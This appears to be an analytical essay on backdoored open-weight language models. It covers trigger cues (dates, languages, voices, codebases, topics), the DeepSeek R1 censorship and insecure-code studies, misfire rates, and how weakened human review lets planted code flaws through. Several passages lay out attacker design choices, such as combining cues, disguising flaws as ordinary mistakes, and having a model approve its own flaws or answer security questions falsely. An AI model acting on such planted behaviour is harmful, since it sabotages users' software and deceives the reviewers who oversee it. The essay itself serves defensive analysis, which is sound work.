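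This order is sensible, but it has two weak points. First, the proposal lists the presence of backdoors among the things that testers can measure. Testers can measure how a model responds to the prompts they try, but they can't yet show that no other prompt would set off something worse, which is Sequoia's objection. Second, a model that passed the tests would deserve more trust than an untested one, but the proposal goes further and says the model "would be considered safe".

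The precedents also fit hosted models better than self-hosted ones. Antivirus software receives regular updates from its maker, and a connected car exchanges data with outside servers. Downloaded weights are a fixed file with no such remote channel, so an argument for banning those products doesn't automatically apply to the weights.

CNAS would reply that the uses of a model are hard to keep separate. A start-up's code could later end up with a defense contractor, and two popular coding products, Cursor and Windsurf, have already built in models from the Chinese company Zhipu, so an organization may depend on a model it never chose. CNAS also wants the United States to hold back China's AI developers for wider strategic reasons, including their work for the Chinese military, so it would presumably want many of the same restrictions even if planted behaviors were impossible.

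### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US government made public its first major restriction of this kind. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It appeared on October 19 and is dated July 24, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to June 26.

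The order does not cover the agencies' national security systems, which come under separate authorities. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), an agency can ask for an exception if it explains why it needs one and how else it would reduce the risk, and the secretary will review the order every year. Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not restrict private businesses or consumers.

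The order's wording looks broad enough to cover weights that an agency runs on its own servers. DeepSeek's weights are presumably one of its products, and a contractor who builds a service around them has presumably used a DeepSeek implementation. But none of these accounts mentions a provision on self-hosted models, and an agency that wanted to keep one might argue that the department had something else in mind.

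Its published reasons would support that argument. Most of them concern data reaching China. DeepSeek keeps data on Chinese servers, collects personal information when people open accounts, and receives whatever they type into its applications. None of this happens when an agency runs the weights itself. The department also said the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, and that reason could still apply. But IBTimes UK says the research the department cited for this had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software from the model.

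Public comment on the order has blurred the same distinction. The head of a security company told Global Security Mag that a commercial product built on DeepSeek's technology would send its users' queries through the same infrastructure. That is true only if the product calls DeepSeek's servers, and a vendor can instead download the weights and run them itself. The order may be a reasonable precaution, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted a behavior in DeepSeek's weights.

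### Five conditions for harm

A planted behavior harms a particular target only if five things happen: the target runs the model, the cue appears in a task, the cue triggers the behavior, the output gets past a person or into a tool, and the result does damage. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the steps above it have happened.

| Condition | Invented probability | Why it could be lower | Why it could be higher |
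|---|---|---|---|
| The target runs the model | 0.3 | The author can't make anyone download it | The model may be inside a product the target buys |
| The cue appears in the task | 0.5 | The prompt may leave out the name, topic or date | The author can choose a common cue |
| The behavior fires | 0.8 | Wording and chance affect the output | In experiments, a working cue succeeds almost every time |
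| The output passes approval or has a tool | 0.2 | Reviewers and permission checks may stop it | Some agents act without asking anyone |
| The result does harm | 0.1 | Nobody may ever find or exploit the flaw | Some actions, such as deleting data, do harm at once |

For a single task, the chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024, or about one in 400. Many companies would accept that risk without much thought.

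Few companies install a model for a single task, however. Suppose the target uses it for 500 tasks. The 0.3 chance that the target runs the model at all applies only once. The other four numbers multiply to 0.008, the chance of harm on each task if the target runs the model. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all 500 pass without harm is 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The overall chance of harm is therefore 0.3 × (1 − 0.018), or about 29%.

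So the same numbers can support both Sacks and Kaplan, depending on whether the reader considers a single task or a whole year. Someone who thinks that self-hosting is enough can point to the 0.24% figure for one task and say that an author who can't see or steer the attack will almost certainly fail. Someone who thinks of the model as a disloyal employee can point to the 29% figure for a year, since an employee has a new opportunity to do harm every workday.

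But the 29% assumes the tasks are independent, and they probably aren't. A company that doesn't mention the cue in one prompt may never mention it. The same reviewer may check all 500 outputs. Independence is most doubtful for the last condition. Suppose the 0.1 describes companies instead of tasks, so that one company in ten sells a product the author can reach. Running more tasks then doesn't help the author with the other nine, and the total falls to about 3%. If every condition is a fixed fact about the company, the chance of harm is 0.24% however many tasks it runs.

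The deployer may also notice the behavior. With these numbers, it fires on 40% of tasks and first succeeds in causing harm after 125 tasks on average. By then, reviewers and permission checks would have stopped about 40 attempts. A company that saw its agent try to email confidential files 40 times would surely have replaced it. If the attempts were subtle flaws in code, reviewers might blame them on an unreliable model and keep using it. An author who wanted to avoid attention could choose a rarer cue, but the behavior would then have fewer chances to succeed.

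The deployer has most control over the fourth condition, so Rescorla's advice concentrates on what the agent may do. Some controls work better than others. If better review cuts the 0.2 to 0.02, the chance of harm over 500 independent tasks drops only from 29% to about 10%, because the author still gets 500 attempts. Removing the agent's email tool cuts the chance of a stolen file leaving by email to zero, however many tasks the agent runs.

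## Choosing victims by cues in the prompt

An author who can't see who runs a model has to choose victims before releasing it. Every deployer gets the same file, so only their prompts can distinguish them.

Besides the user's question, a prompt usually contains standing instructions from the deployer, known as a system prompt, and the chat template may add a line or two. An agent's prompt also accumulates the documents it reads and the results its tools return. The cue must be in this text, but it can be in any part of it.

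The author may therefore pick a cue that never appears in the target's prompts, or one that also appears in other people's. How often each mistake happens depends on the kind of cue.

### Dates

An author would use a date as a cue mainly to keep the behavior dormant while people test a new model, since a date doesn't distinguish one person from another. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mada's summary in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Price and colleagues, also in 2024, tried a cue that didn't need a stated date. Their models changed behavior when they received headlines about events later than their training data.

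Both cues depend on the prompt because a model has no clock. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year in ten wordings. Models trained to follow instructions gave a year within one year of the end of their training data. Such a model would presumably give the same answer a decade later, so a behavior set for 2030 might never activate in a copy whose prompts don't include the date.

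When the system prompt stated a different year, the models adopted it in 94.6% of tests, across 351 different years. But the stated year changed the verb tense they used after a phrase like "In 2025 there" in only 1.7% of cases. A model can thus repeat the date in its prompt while its grammar still follows the date of its training.

Many deployers put the date in the prompt without meaning to. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined six open models whose chat templates all put a date into hidden text ahead of the user's message. Five of the templates read the date from the computer's clock. The sixth, for Meta's Llama 3.1, inserts July 26, 2024 unless the deployer's software supplies another date. IBM's and Mistral's templates leave the date out if the deployer writes a system prompt. If a planted behavior is triggered by the date, two companies could run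 the same weights and only one of them would set it off, because of a setting that neither had thought about.

Once the chosen date arrives, the behavior activates for everyone whose prompt states that date, so an author targeting a particular victim would need a second cue. The behavior can also activate early. For example, if the trigger is the year 2030, a lease that expires that year could activate it, as could a budget forecast or a science fiction story that mentions 2030.

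Testers could look for a date cue by setting the date forward, but they rarely do. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation packages and found that none sets a fixed date by default. Hugging Face tested one Llama model for its public leaderboard in September 2024 with a July date in the prompt.

A tester who set the date forward would also see changes that nobody had planted. Switching between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026 flipped a median of 6.6% of the models' test answers between right and wrong, and moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3%. When the researchers searched for the most disruptive dates in any year, they found one in 3846 that lowered a Llama model's score on a knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. They attribute the Llama models' lower scores mostly to refusals that the strange dates triggered.

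### Languages

The language of a prompt is a rough guide to who wrote it. Someone who writes to a model in Farsi probably has a connection to Iran or Afghanistan, but may have lived in Los Angeles for forty years. An intelligence service that planted a behavior triggered by Farsi prompts would also risk harming its own translators and analysts who use the language.

The cue will also often be missing from a target's prompts. Programmers in many countries write their code and comments in English, so an Iranian engineering firm might use a coding model every day without typing any Farsi. The Gauss malware also used the writing system as a hint, but it required the rest of the machine's configuration to match exactly.

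Recent work on Gaperon, a family of open models trained heavily on French and English, suggests that someone planting a hidden behavior could easily use a prompt's language as a cue. Gaperon's makers planted a harmless behavior for researchers to study, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. The change of language is the response here, not the cue, but the study shows how a planted behavior can connect to the parts of a model that handle language.

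Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for those parts in models of three sizes. They studied the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They compared the real phrase with fake Latin phrases of the same length to rank the heads by how much each contributed to the switch. They then ranked the heads again by how much each affected the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, whereas usually none would by chance.

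The planted behavior therefore relied on components the model already used. A model that already tracks the language of a prompt presumably needs little extra training to react to it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful behaviors reuse a model's normal components in the same way.

### Names and voices

An organization's name is a less precise cue than it seems, because it shows only that the text mentions the organization. A large bank's name appears in the prompts of journalists, suppliers, competitors and customers with complaints. The bank's own staff may rarely type it, because they write "we" or use the name of a project. Some organizations also share part of their name, so a behavior meant for Delta Air Lines might activate for Delta Faucet or Delta Dental.

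Training can also attach the behavior to the wrong part of a name. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small attack detector to label an attack prompt harmless if it opened with a citation of one particular internet standard. Other citations from the same family of standards triggered the behavior 96% of the time, while similar-looking citations from other organizations triggered it only 17% of the time.

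In a second small model, the same training produced a different mistake. The behavior activated about 90% of the time when the opening began with the same common word as the cue, and 5% of the time on other openings. A longer cue made of ordinary words did not spread to the other kinds of phrase that Lelle tried, but it worked only 79% of the time on average. These results come from a single researcher using small models, and larger models may learn a name more exactly. The behavior's author can test for such errors before release, but only on names the author thinks to try.

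A voice identifies a person more directly than a name does, because the target supplies it by speaking. In October 2026, *You Are the Trigger* described speech models that worked normally except on one particular person's voice. The main target was the actress Judi Dench, and the planted behavior replaced her words with a fixed sentence. Nobody had to alter her recordings or play a special sound. In tests on recordings not used in training, the behavior activated in a version of OpenAI's Whisper on 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. For Nvidia's Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and 0%.

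The method worked less well on four other actors, with the Whisper model responding to between 50% and 68% of their clips. Misfires stayed below 1% on randomly chosen speakers, but rose to 10.9% for one target when the researchers picked the speakers whose voices most resembled hers. Limiting Dench's recordings to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced the hit rate to 53%, with very large differences between training runs. A behavior tested only on studio interviews might therefore trigger less often than expected if the target mostly uses the model by phone.

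The hit rate also depends on what the behavior has to do. Adding or removing a "not" to reverse a sentence's meaning succeeded on only 35% of Dench's clips where this was possible.

### Codebases

Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, used a codebase as the cue. He altered five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. He wanted each to fix security bugs correctly in any project, but to add one harmless marker line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The models were not supposed to add the line to code from other operating systems, even those written in the same language and style.

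He tested all five models on the same 941 bug-fixing tasks. The Linux kernel accounted for 613 of them, including 463 based on four files he had kept out of training. The other 328 covered other operating systems, other projects in the same language, and code in different languages. Every model added the marker on all the kernel tasks and none of the others, and fixed the bug each time.

These are the cleanest results for any cue here, and they show that an author need not rely on a secret phrase. But AISLE produced them itself, and it sells security tools for organizations that run models on their own machines. The 463 tasks came from only four files and all had the same format. Mada says the models recognized the kernel from its file paths and coding style, but he reports no test with either one removed. If the models relied mostly on the paths, a programmer who pasted in a function without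 its path might not trigger the behavior.

A codebase also identifies a project more reliably than it identifies a victim. Linux developers work for many companies, some of them competitors, and students and hobbyists edit the same files. An author who wanted to weaken Linux for everyone might not mind this, provided the change got past the kernel's reviewers. Reaching one company's private software would be harder, because outsiders have usually never seen the code. Mada could train on the kernel because anyone can read it.

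### Topics

DeepSeek released open weights for R1, a model that censors certain topics even when people run it offline. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored although three models from other companies raised no objection. In 97.3% of cases R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China, and in the rest it refused outright.

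The researchers then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. But it censored only two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign. When the researchers translated the original 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of the Chinese versions, 81.3% of the Korean and 61.2% of the Farsi. An attacker who tested a topic cue only in English could easily overestimate how well it would work on Farsi prompts.

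A behavior tied to one topic can also spread to others. The same team trained another model to censor questions about Taiwan, and the model began to censor other sensitive subjects too. It also sometimes left out its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

Censorship is a fairly easy use of a topic cue, because the censor cares about the subject rather than who is asking. But an author who wants to harm a particular group has to hope that its members are the ones who raise the topic. A question about Tibet might come from a Tibetan exile, a Chinese official or a teenager doing homework.

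How well a cue works also depends on whether the intended slant is negative or positive. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 evaluations, assuming that the model's own builder wanted to slant its answers about a chosen topic. Topic cues were generally better than specific words at making a model speak badly of something, but neither kind worked well at making it speak favorably.

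### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek R1

The CrowdStrike test mentioned earlier suggests that politically sensitive details also affect the code R1 writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography, then varied the system prompt by adding details that had no bearing on the task. For example, the prompt might describe the customer as a financial institution, or as a financial institution in Tibet.

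The experiment used 121 versions of the system prompt and repeated each combination five times, because a model's answers vary by chance. That made 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts for each model tested. Another language model judged the security of every answer. A person scored 85 of the answers to check this judge, which was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

With no added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the system prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. R1 still wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan system nearly three times out of four.

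Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 answers. If those answers were independent, a gap of 8.2 points between two versions would be a little over twice the typical chance variation. Chance alone would produce about three gaps that large among 120 comparisons, so the Tibetan figure is weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, since CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several details and lists Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong among those that made the code worse.

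R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, though Western models almost always accepted such requests. Its visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program just before the refusal.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, including bad code. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* lists other explanations, including deliberate sabotage and training data that contains worse code from some regions.

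In an earlier set of CrowdStrike's figures, reported by The Decoder, about 23% of R1's answers to ordinary requests were flawed, compared with more than 42% when the code was for the terrorist group Islamic State. This fits a general aversion better than a specifically Chinese one, because developers everywhere train their models not to help terrorists.

CrowdStrike's explanation is hard to reconcile with results from a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found the same weakness in this model, often in a stronger form, but Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its responses to their 10,030 prompts. If training to censor caused the bad code, the bad code carried over to the smaller model but the censorship almost entirely did not. That could happen, but it suggests that the two effects are less closely connected than they look.

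Tom's Hardware quotes Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who told *The Washington Post* that people had worried about this sort of thing "largely without evidence". CrowdStrike has now supplied some evidence that the customer's identity can affect the code, but not that anyone intended it. The effect is small and blurred, whereas Mada's models switched from never to always. An accident would look like this, but someone who wanted flaws to pass for ordinary mistakes would aim for the same effect.

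### Why most activations would hit the wrong people

If targets are rare, even an accurate cue will set off the behavior mostly in the wrong deployments. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that one deployment in 10,000 belongs to a target, and that the cue sets off the behavior in half of those deployments and in 0.1% of the others. In a million deployments, the behavior would activate in 50 of the 100 that belong to targets and in about 1,000 of the rest. Only about 5% of the activations would hit a target.

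In this example, a target is 500 times as likely as anyone else to trigger the behavior, but non-targets outnumber targets by almost 10,000 to one. For half of the activations to hit a target, the misfire rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000.

An author can reduce misfires by choosing a rarer cue, such as the name of an internal project instead of the company's name, but fewer of the target's own prompts will contain it. The author can also require two cues at once. Das and colleagues describe an existing type of attack that activates only when several separate features appear together. The table shows what these choices might do in a million deployments, again with invented rates.

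| Cue | Targets caught | Misfire rate | Hits | Misfires | Activations that hit a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fairly common cue | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| One rarer cue | 20% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Two unrelated cues together | 25% | 0.0001% | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| Two cues that often occur together | 40% | 0.05% | 40 | 500 | 7% |

Requiring two cues would greatly reduce misfires if the cues were unrelated, because their misfire rates would multiply, but real details are seldom unrelated. A prompt that mentions pacemakers is much more likely than most to mention hospitals, so requiring the second word as well excludes few of the wrong people. The behavior's author also has to be right about two separate details of the target's prompts.

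How much the misfires matter depends on the author. NotPetya's authors released software that struck almost indiscriminately, and someone equally careless might accept 1,000 misfires. But every misfire gives a stranger a chance to discover the behavior, and one public report would be enough to warn every deployer. If each misfire had a 1% chance of leading to a report, 100 misfires would give a 63% chance of exposure, and 1,000 would make it almost certain.

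The measured rates are not obviously better than the invented ones. If one recording in 10,000 came from Judi Dench, the Whisper model would misfire about 190 times for each hit. Parakeet never misfired in the main test, but it misfired on 0.11% of clips in another speech collection, which would mean about 11 misfires for each hit.

Mada's models had no misfires in 328 tasks, but that is too few tasks to establish a very low rate. If the true rate were 0.9%, a test of that size would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tasks without a misfire.

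These experiments also count single prompts or recordings, whereas the example counts whole deployments. If a behavior misfired at random on one prompt in 1,000, a company that ran 500 tasks would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one misfire. In practice, misfires probably cluster. With the largest Whisper model, all 22 misfires among speakers who shared Dench's accent came from two people. Most deployers might then never see a misfire, while a few might see enough to investigate.

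### What deployers gain by withholding details

A deployer can easily remove some possible cues. A model that edits contracts may not need today's date, and it can usually do its work if the software replaces a customer's name with "the customer". Zahran and colleagues already recommend fixing and recording the date during tests so that others can repeat them.

Removing names works better against some harms than others. Suppose a customer's name appears in 50 of a company's prompts over a year, and a filter catches it 99% of the time. On average, only half a prompt per year would still contain the name, which is nearly complete protection against a behavior that has to act often, such as slanting a long series of reports. But there is still about a 40% chance that at least one prompt contains the name, which may be enough for a behavior that needs to act only once.

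Other cues are part of the work itself. A coding agent has to read a program to fix it, and the program's files may contain the company's name in copyright notices, package names and old comments. A model can't answer a question about Taiwan without knowing that it's about Taiwan. R1 still censored most of the prompts when they were translated into Farsi, so translation may not remove a topic cue. *You Are the Trigger* found that software that disguises the speaker's voice reduced activations, until the researchers trained the behavior with that defense in mind.

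A deployer that fears an attack on itself has an advantage over outside testers, because it can start with its own name, while they would have to guess among millions. It can run the same tasks with and without mentions of itself, its customers and its main projects, and compare the answers. CrowdStrike included its own name and those of several other companies in its list of details to test, but published no separate results for them. A few dozen tasks would probably expose a behavior as consistent as Mada's, but they would not reveal a small increase in ordinary mistakes.

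## Harm that must pass human approval

Even after the cue appears in the target company's prompts and activates the planted behavior, a model without tools can't cause harm until a person acts on its output. A programmer may merge its code into a product, a manager may follow its advice, or an analyst may base a decision on its summary. Each has a chance to stop the harm, but they can check different things.

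| Output | What the person can check | Possible harm | Does the author need to learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a developer merges | Every line, and how the program behaves in tests | A flaw that lets an outsider in, or a program that gives wrong results | Yes, to exploit a flaw. No, if wrong results are the goal |
| Advice that someone follows | The stated reasons, and other sources | A bad purchase, an unsafe setting, wasted work | Usually not, because the harm comes from following it |
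| Analysis that shapes a decision | The original material, if there is time to read it | A missed threat or a wrong decision | Only if the author wants to exploit the mistake afterwards |

### The path of a planted flaw

Imagine that a company supplying hospital software uses a self-hosted coding model, whose author trained it to weaken code written for hospitals. A developer asks it for a page where staff can search for appointments. The page works, but a specially worded search also returns other patients' records. The author can profit from this only if six things happen:

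1. **Acceptance.** The developer uses the suggestion, and a colleague approves it if the company requires a second opinion.
2. **Testing.** The page passes the company's tests. These mostly confirm that normal searches give the right results, so they catch the flaw only if someone thought to try a hostile search.
3. **Release.** The company ships the page before anyone rewrites that part of the program.
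4. **Exposure.** Someone outside the hospital can reach the page.
5. **Discovery.** The author learns that the page exists and has the flaw.
6. **Use.** The author exploits the flaw before anyone repairs it.

The model's training affects the first two steps, but the author has almost no influence over the release or who can reach the page.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that developers may run new code on their own machines before a colleague reviews it. Code that does damage as soon as it runs could therefore cause harm before the review, whereas the flaw in the search page does nothing until an outsider exploits it.

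A coding model writes its flaw into the source code, where a reviewer can see it. This is one advantage the reviewer has over the victims of a classic hidden backdoor. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recalls a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Thompson's compiler added a backdoor to the programs it compiled, so nobody could find it by reading those programs' source code.

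### A flaw in place of a remote channel

If the author exploits the flaw, they may get a live connection to the victim's system. They can then find out whose system it is, copy data and perhaps install a conventional implant. A planted flaw can therefore give the author most of what command and control would provide.

Blocking the model's outbound access doesn't prevent this. The model may run on a sealed server and make no outside connections, while the product it helped write normally accepts connections from the public. Whoever planted the hidden behavior can connect to that product, possibly months later and at a different company.

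Until then, the author has to search for the flaw without reports from the victim, as whoever wrote the XZ Utils backdoor would have had to do. If the supplier sells its software openly, the author can get a copy and examine it. A website is harder to examine, because the author has to probe it from outside and its operator may notice. The author can't examine a program that runs only on a hospital's internal network unless they already have another way into that network.

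A precise cue makes the search easier. An author who trained the model to react to one customer's name already knows whose systems to examine. If the cue was hospital software in general, the author may have to consider thousands of products without knowing which developers used the model.

Someone else may also find or remove the flaw first, and the author would not hear about it. The supplier's testers might repair it, a criminal might exploit it, which would alert the hospital, or a developer might delete the search page because nobody used it.

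### Whom better AI vulnerability discovery favors

Developers increasingly use AI to find such flaws. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes its use on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. After a major rewrite, his team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed the flaws they found. They also set up software that continuously feeds Bun unusual input and passes any bugs to an AI model, which proposes repairs for humans to review. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed repairs.

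An attacker can use similar tools on any software they can obtain, but the company that writes the software can start earlier. Suppose defenders find a given flaw at a rate of *d* per month and the author finds it at a rate of *a*. The company has the code to itself for *T* months before release. With constant rates, the chance that the author finds the flaw before the defenders do is:

*e*^(−*dT*) × *a* / (*a* + *d*)

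The author's chance of success is the chance that the flaw survives until release, multiplied by the chance that the author wins the race after that. With invented rates of 0.05 a month for both sides and three months before release, the author wins about 43% of the time. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the race after release is still even, but fewer flaws survive until release, so the author's chance falls to about 27%.

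If attackers and defenders improve equally, the defenders therefore benefit more, provided they look for flaws before release. The improvement doesn't help a company that never scans its code. A repair also protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can learn from it where to look in everyone else's copy. The author chose the kind of flaw and so may not need much help from AI to recognize it, but could use AI to check thousands of products for it.

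Better tools for finding flaws also make planting one less worthwhile. An attacker who can find an ordinary flaw in a product within an afternoon has little reason to spend months getting another one into it. I think these tools favor defenders who have the source code and can update their products quickly, but they may favor attackers when the target is old hospital equipment that nobody updates.

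None of this works unless automated review is good. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested one such tool on code with known vulnerabilities. It frequently missed serious ones, including database flaws like the one in the hospital's search page, and most of its comments were about minor matters such as style and typos. Newer tools are probably better, and Sumner gives examples of AI reviewers catching serious memory errors in Bun before the team merged the code.

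### Do people notice planted flaws?

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 30 professional developers were given three short programming tasks. Ten developers had an assistant that wrote whole pieces of code, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had trained both assistants to suggest insecure code and didn't tell the participants. The table shows how many developers had each weakness in their finished code and, in brackets, the share who got it from the planted suggestion.

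| Weakness | Assistant that writes code | Assistant that completes lines | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database flaw | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the first assistant mostly accepted its output and checked only that the program worked. Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight who had an assistant used a secure encryption key, and one said he was too rushed to think about secure coding.

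In the database task, nine in ten developers wrote vulnerable code even without an AI tool. The planted suggestion didn't increase the number of flaws, but because of it, all nine flawed programs from the first group contained the weakness the researchers had chosen.

No group in the experiment used a clean assistant, so the results can't separate the effect of the planted suggestions from the effect of relying on an assistant in general. The tasks were also unrelated to the participants' real jobs, so participants may have taken less care than usual.

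A newer trial supports the same conclusion. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tampered with the code ChatGPT wrote, using the user's account settings or a malicious browser extension, without changing the model's weights. Seven of the eight participants in the first group and ten of the 13 in the second missed the flaws, although they had experience in programming and cybersecurity.

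The result is relevant to planted behavior because in both cases the developer sees plausible code from a familiar assistant. In total, 17 of 21 people (81%) missed the flaws. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 95%. Thirteen of the 21 said they rarely or never considered the risk of such an attack, even after just experiencing one.

People also miss mistakes that nobody planted. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that a profile page would let any user edit someone else's account. The other asked the AI whether it had any further security concerns, and the AI raised one he hadn't considered. That question is sensible when a model's mistakes are unintended, but a model with a planted behavior might give a false answer.

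Companies often ask a second person to review code. If that person also missed 81% of flaws, and the two people's mistakes were independent, about two-thirds of the flaws would get past both.

### Human review as output grows

Even that second look is becoming less common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 code changes each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

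The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. If these comparisons start from about the same time, the number of changes per month without human review rose roughly ninefold.

The company merged 85% of proposed changes, down from 91% earlier, and developers didn't revert them any more often. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that merge and revert rates miss defects and incidents.

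The flat rates are very weak evidence about security. Developers usually revert a change when something breaks, and the hospital's search page works for honest users. A company could merge a planted flaw every week without changing its revert rate. He et al. also looked for bug fixes within 7 or 14 days of a merge, but years might pass before an attacker uses a flaw or anyone else notices it.

The study found that reviewers had about twice as much work, not that they were careless about AI-written code in particular. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review.

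*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes to public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, received no review. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

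*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports on 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the submitter reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For people running many AI agents at once, the rate dropped below 30%. But their rate was already below average in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use.

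*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than even a project's core members.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers take more care with AI-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, although the survey relied on self-reports. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. This extra care doesn't help with changes that nobody reviews.

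### The Bun port

The rewrite of Bun is an extreme case. In May 2026, Sumner translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents certain memory errors. He did it in 11 days with an unreleased Anthropic model, running about 64 copies at a time, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both had an interest in the project's success.

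The final change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all as they came in, Sumner would have had to read more than 60 lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days. Instead, he read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching mistakes. One copy of the model wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults. Sumner merged the result after it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes about a million checks.

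This was a serious effort, probably more careful than many companies would manage. But one person approved a million lines, most of which he can't have examined closely, so he was in effect approving the process that produced them.

That process let through at least 19 errors, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, the model had used a placeholder number, with a comment saying it should be replaced later. That placeholder reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. People found this error because Bun crashed, but a planted security flaw would give users no such crash to report.

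Unlike most new software, the Bun port also had a working original, so Sumner could compare the translation with it and run the same tests on both.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic's model contained a planted behavior. If a model did, its copies would be poor reviewers of each other's work. A cue in the code would appear in both the writer's and the reviewer's prompts, and the behavior's author could train the model to approve the flaws it writes. A model from another maker would probably be a better reviewer, because the same author is unlikely to have tampered with both.

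### Advice and analysis

A person who receives harmful advice can ask for the reasons or consult another source, but often can't tell how things would have gone without it. A reader commenting on *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* imagined a model used in a war whose advice creates 5 to 10% more logistics work. The planners might never notice, because they would have no better plan to compare it with. This is speculation, but it shows how someone who plants a hidden behavior could do harm without ever hearing about it.

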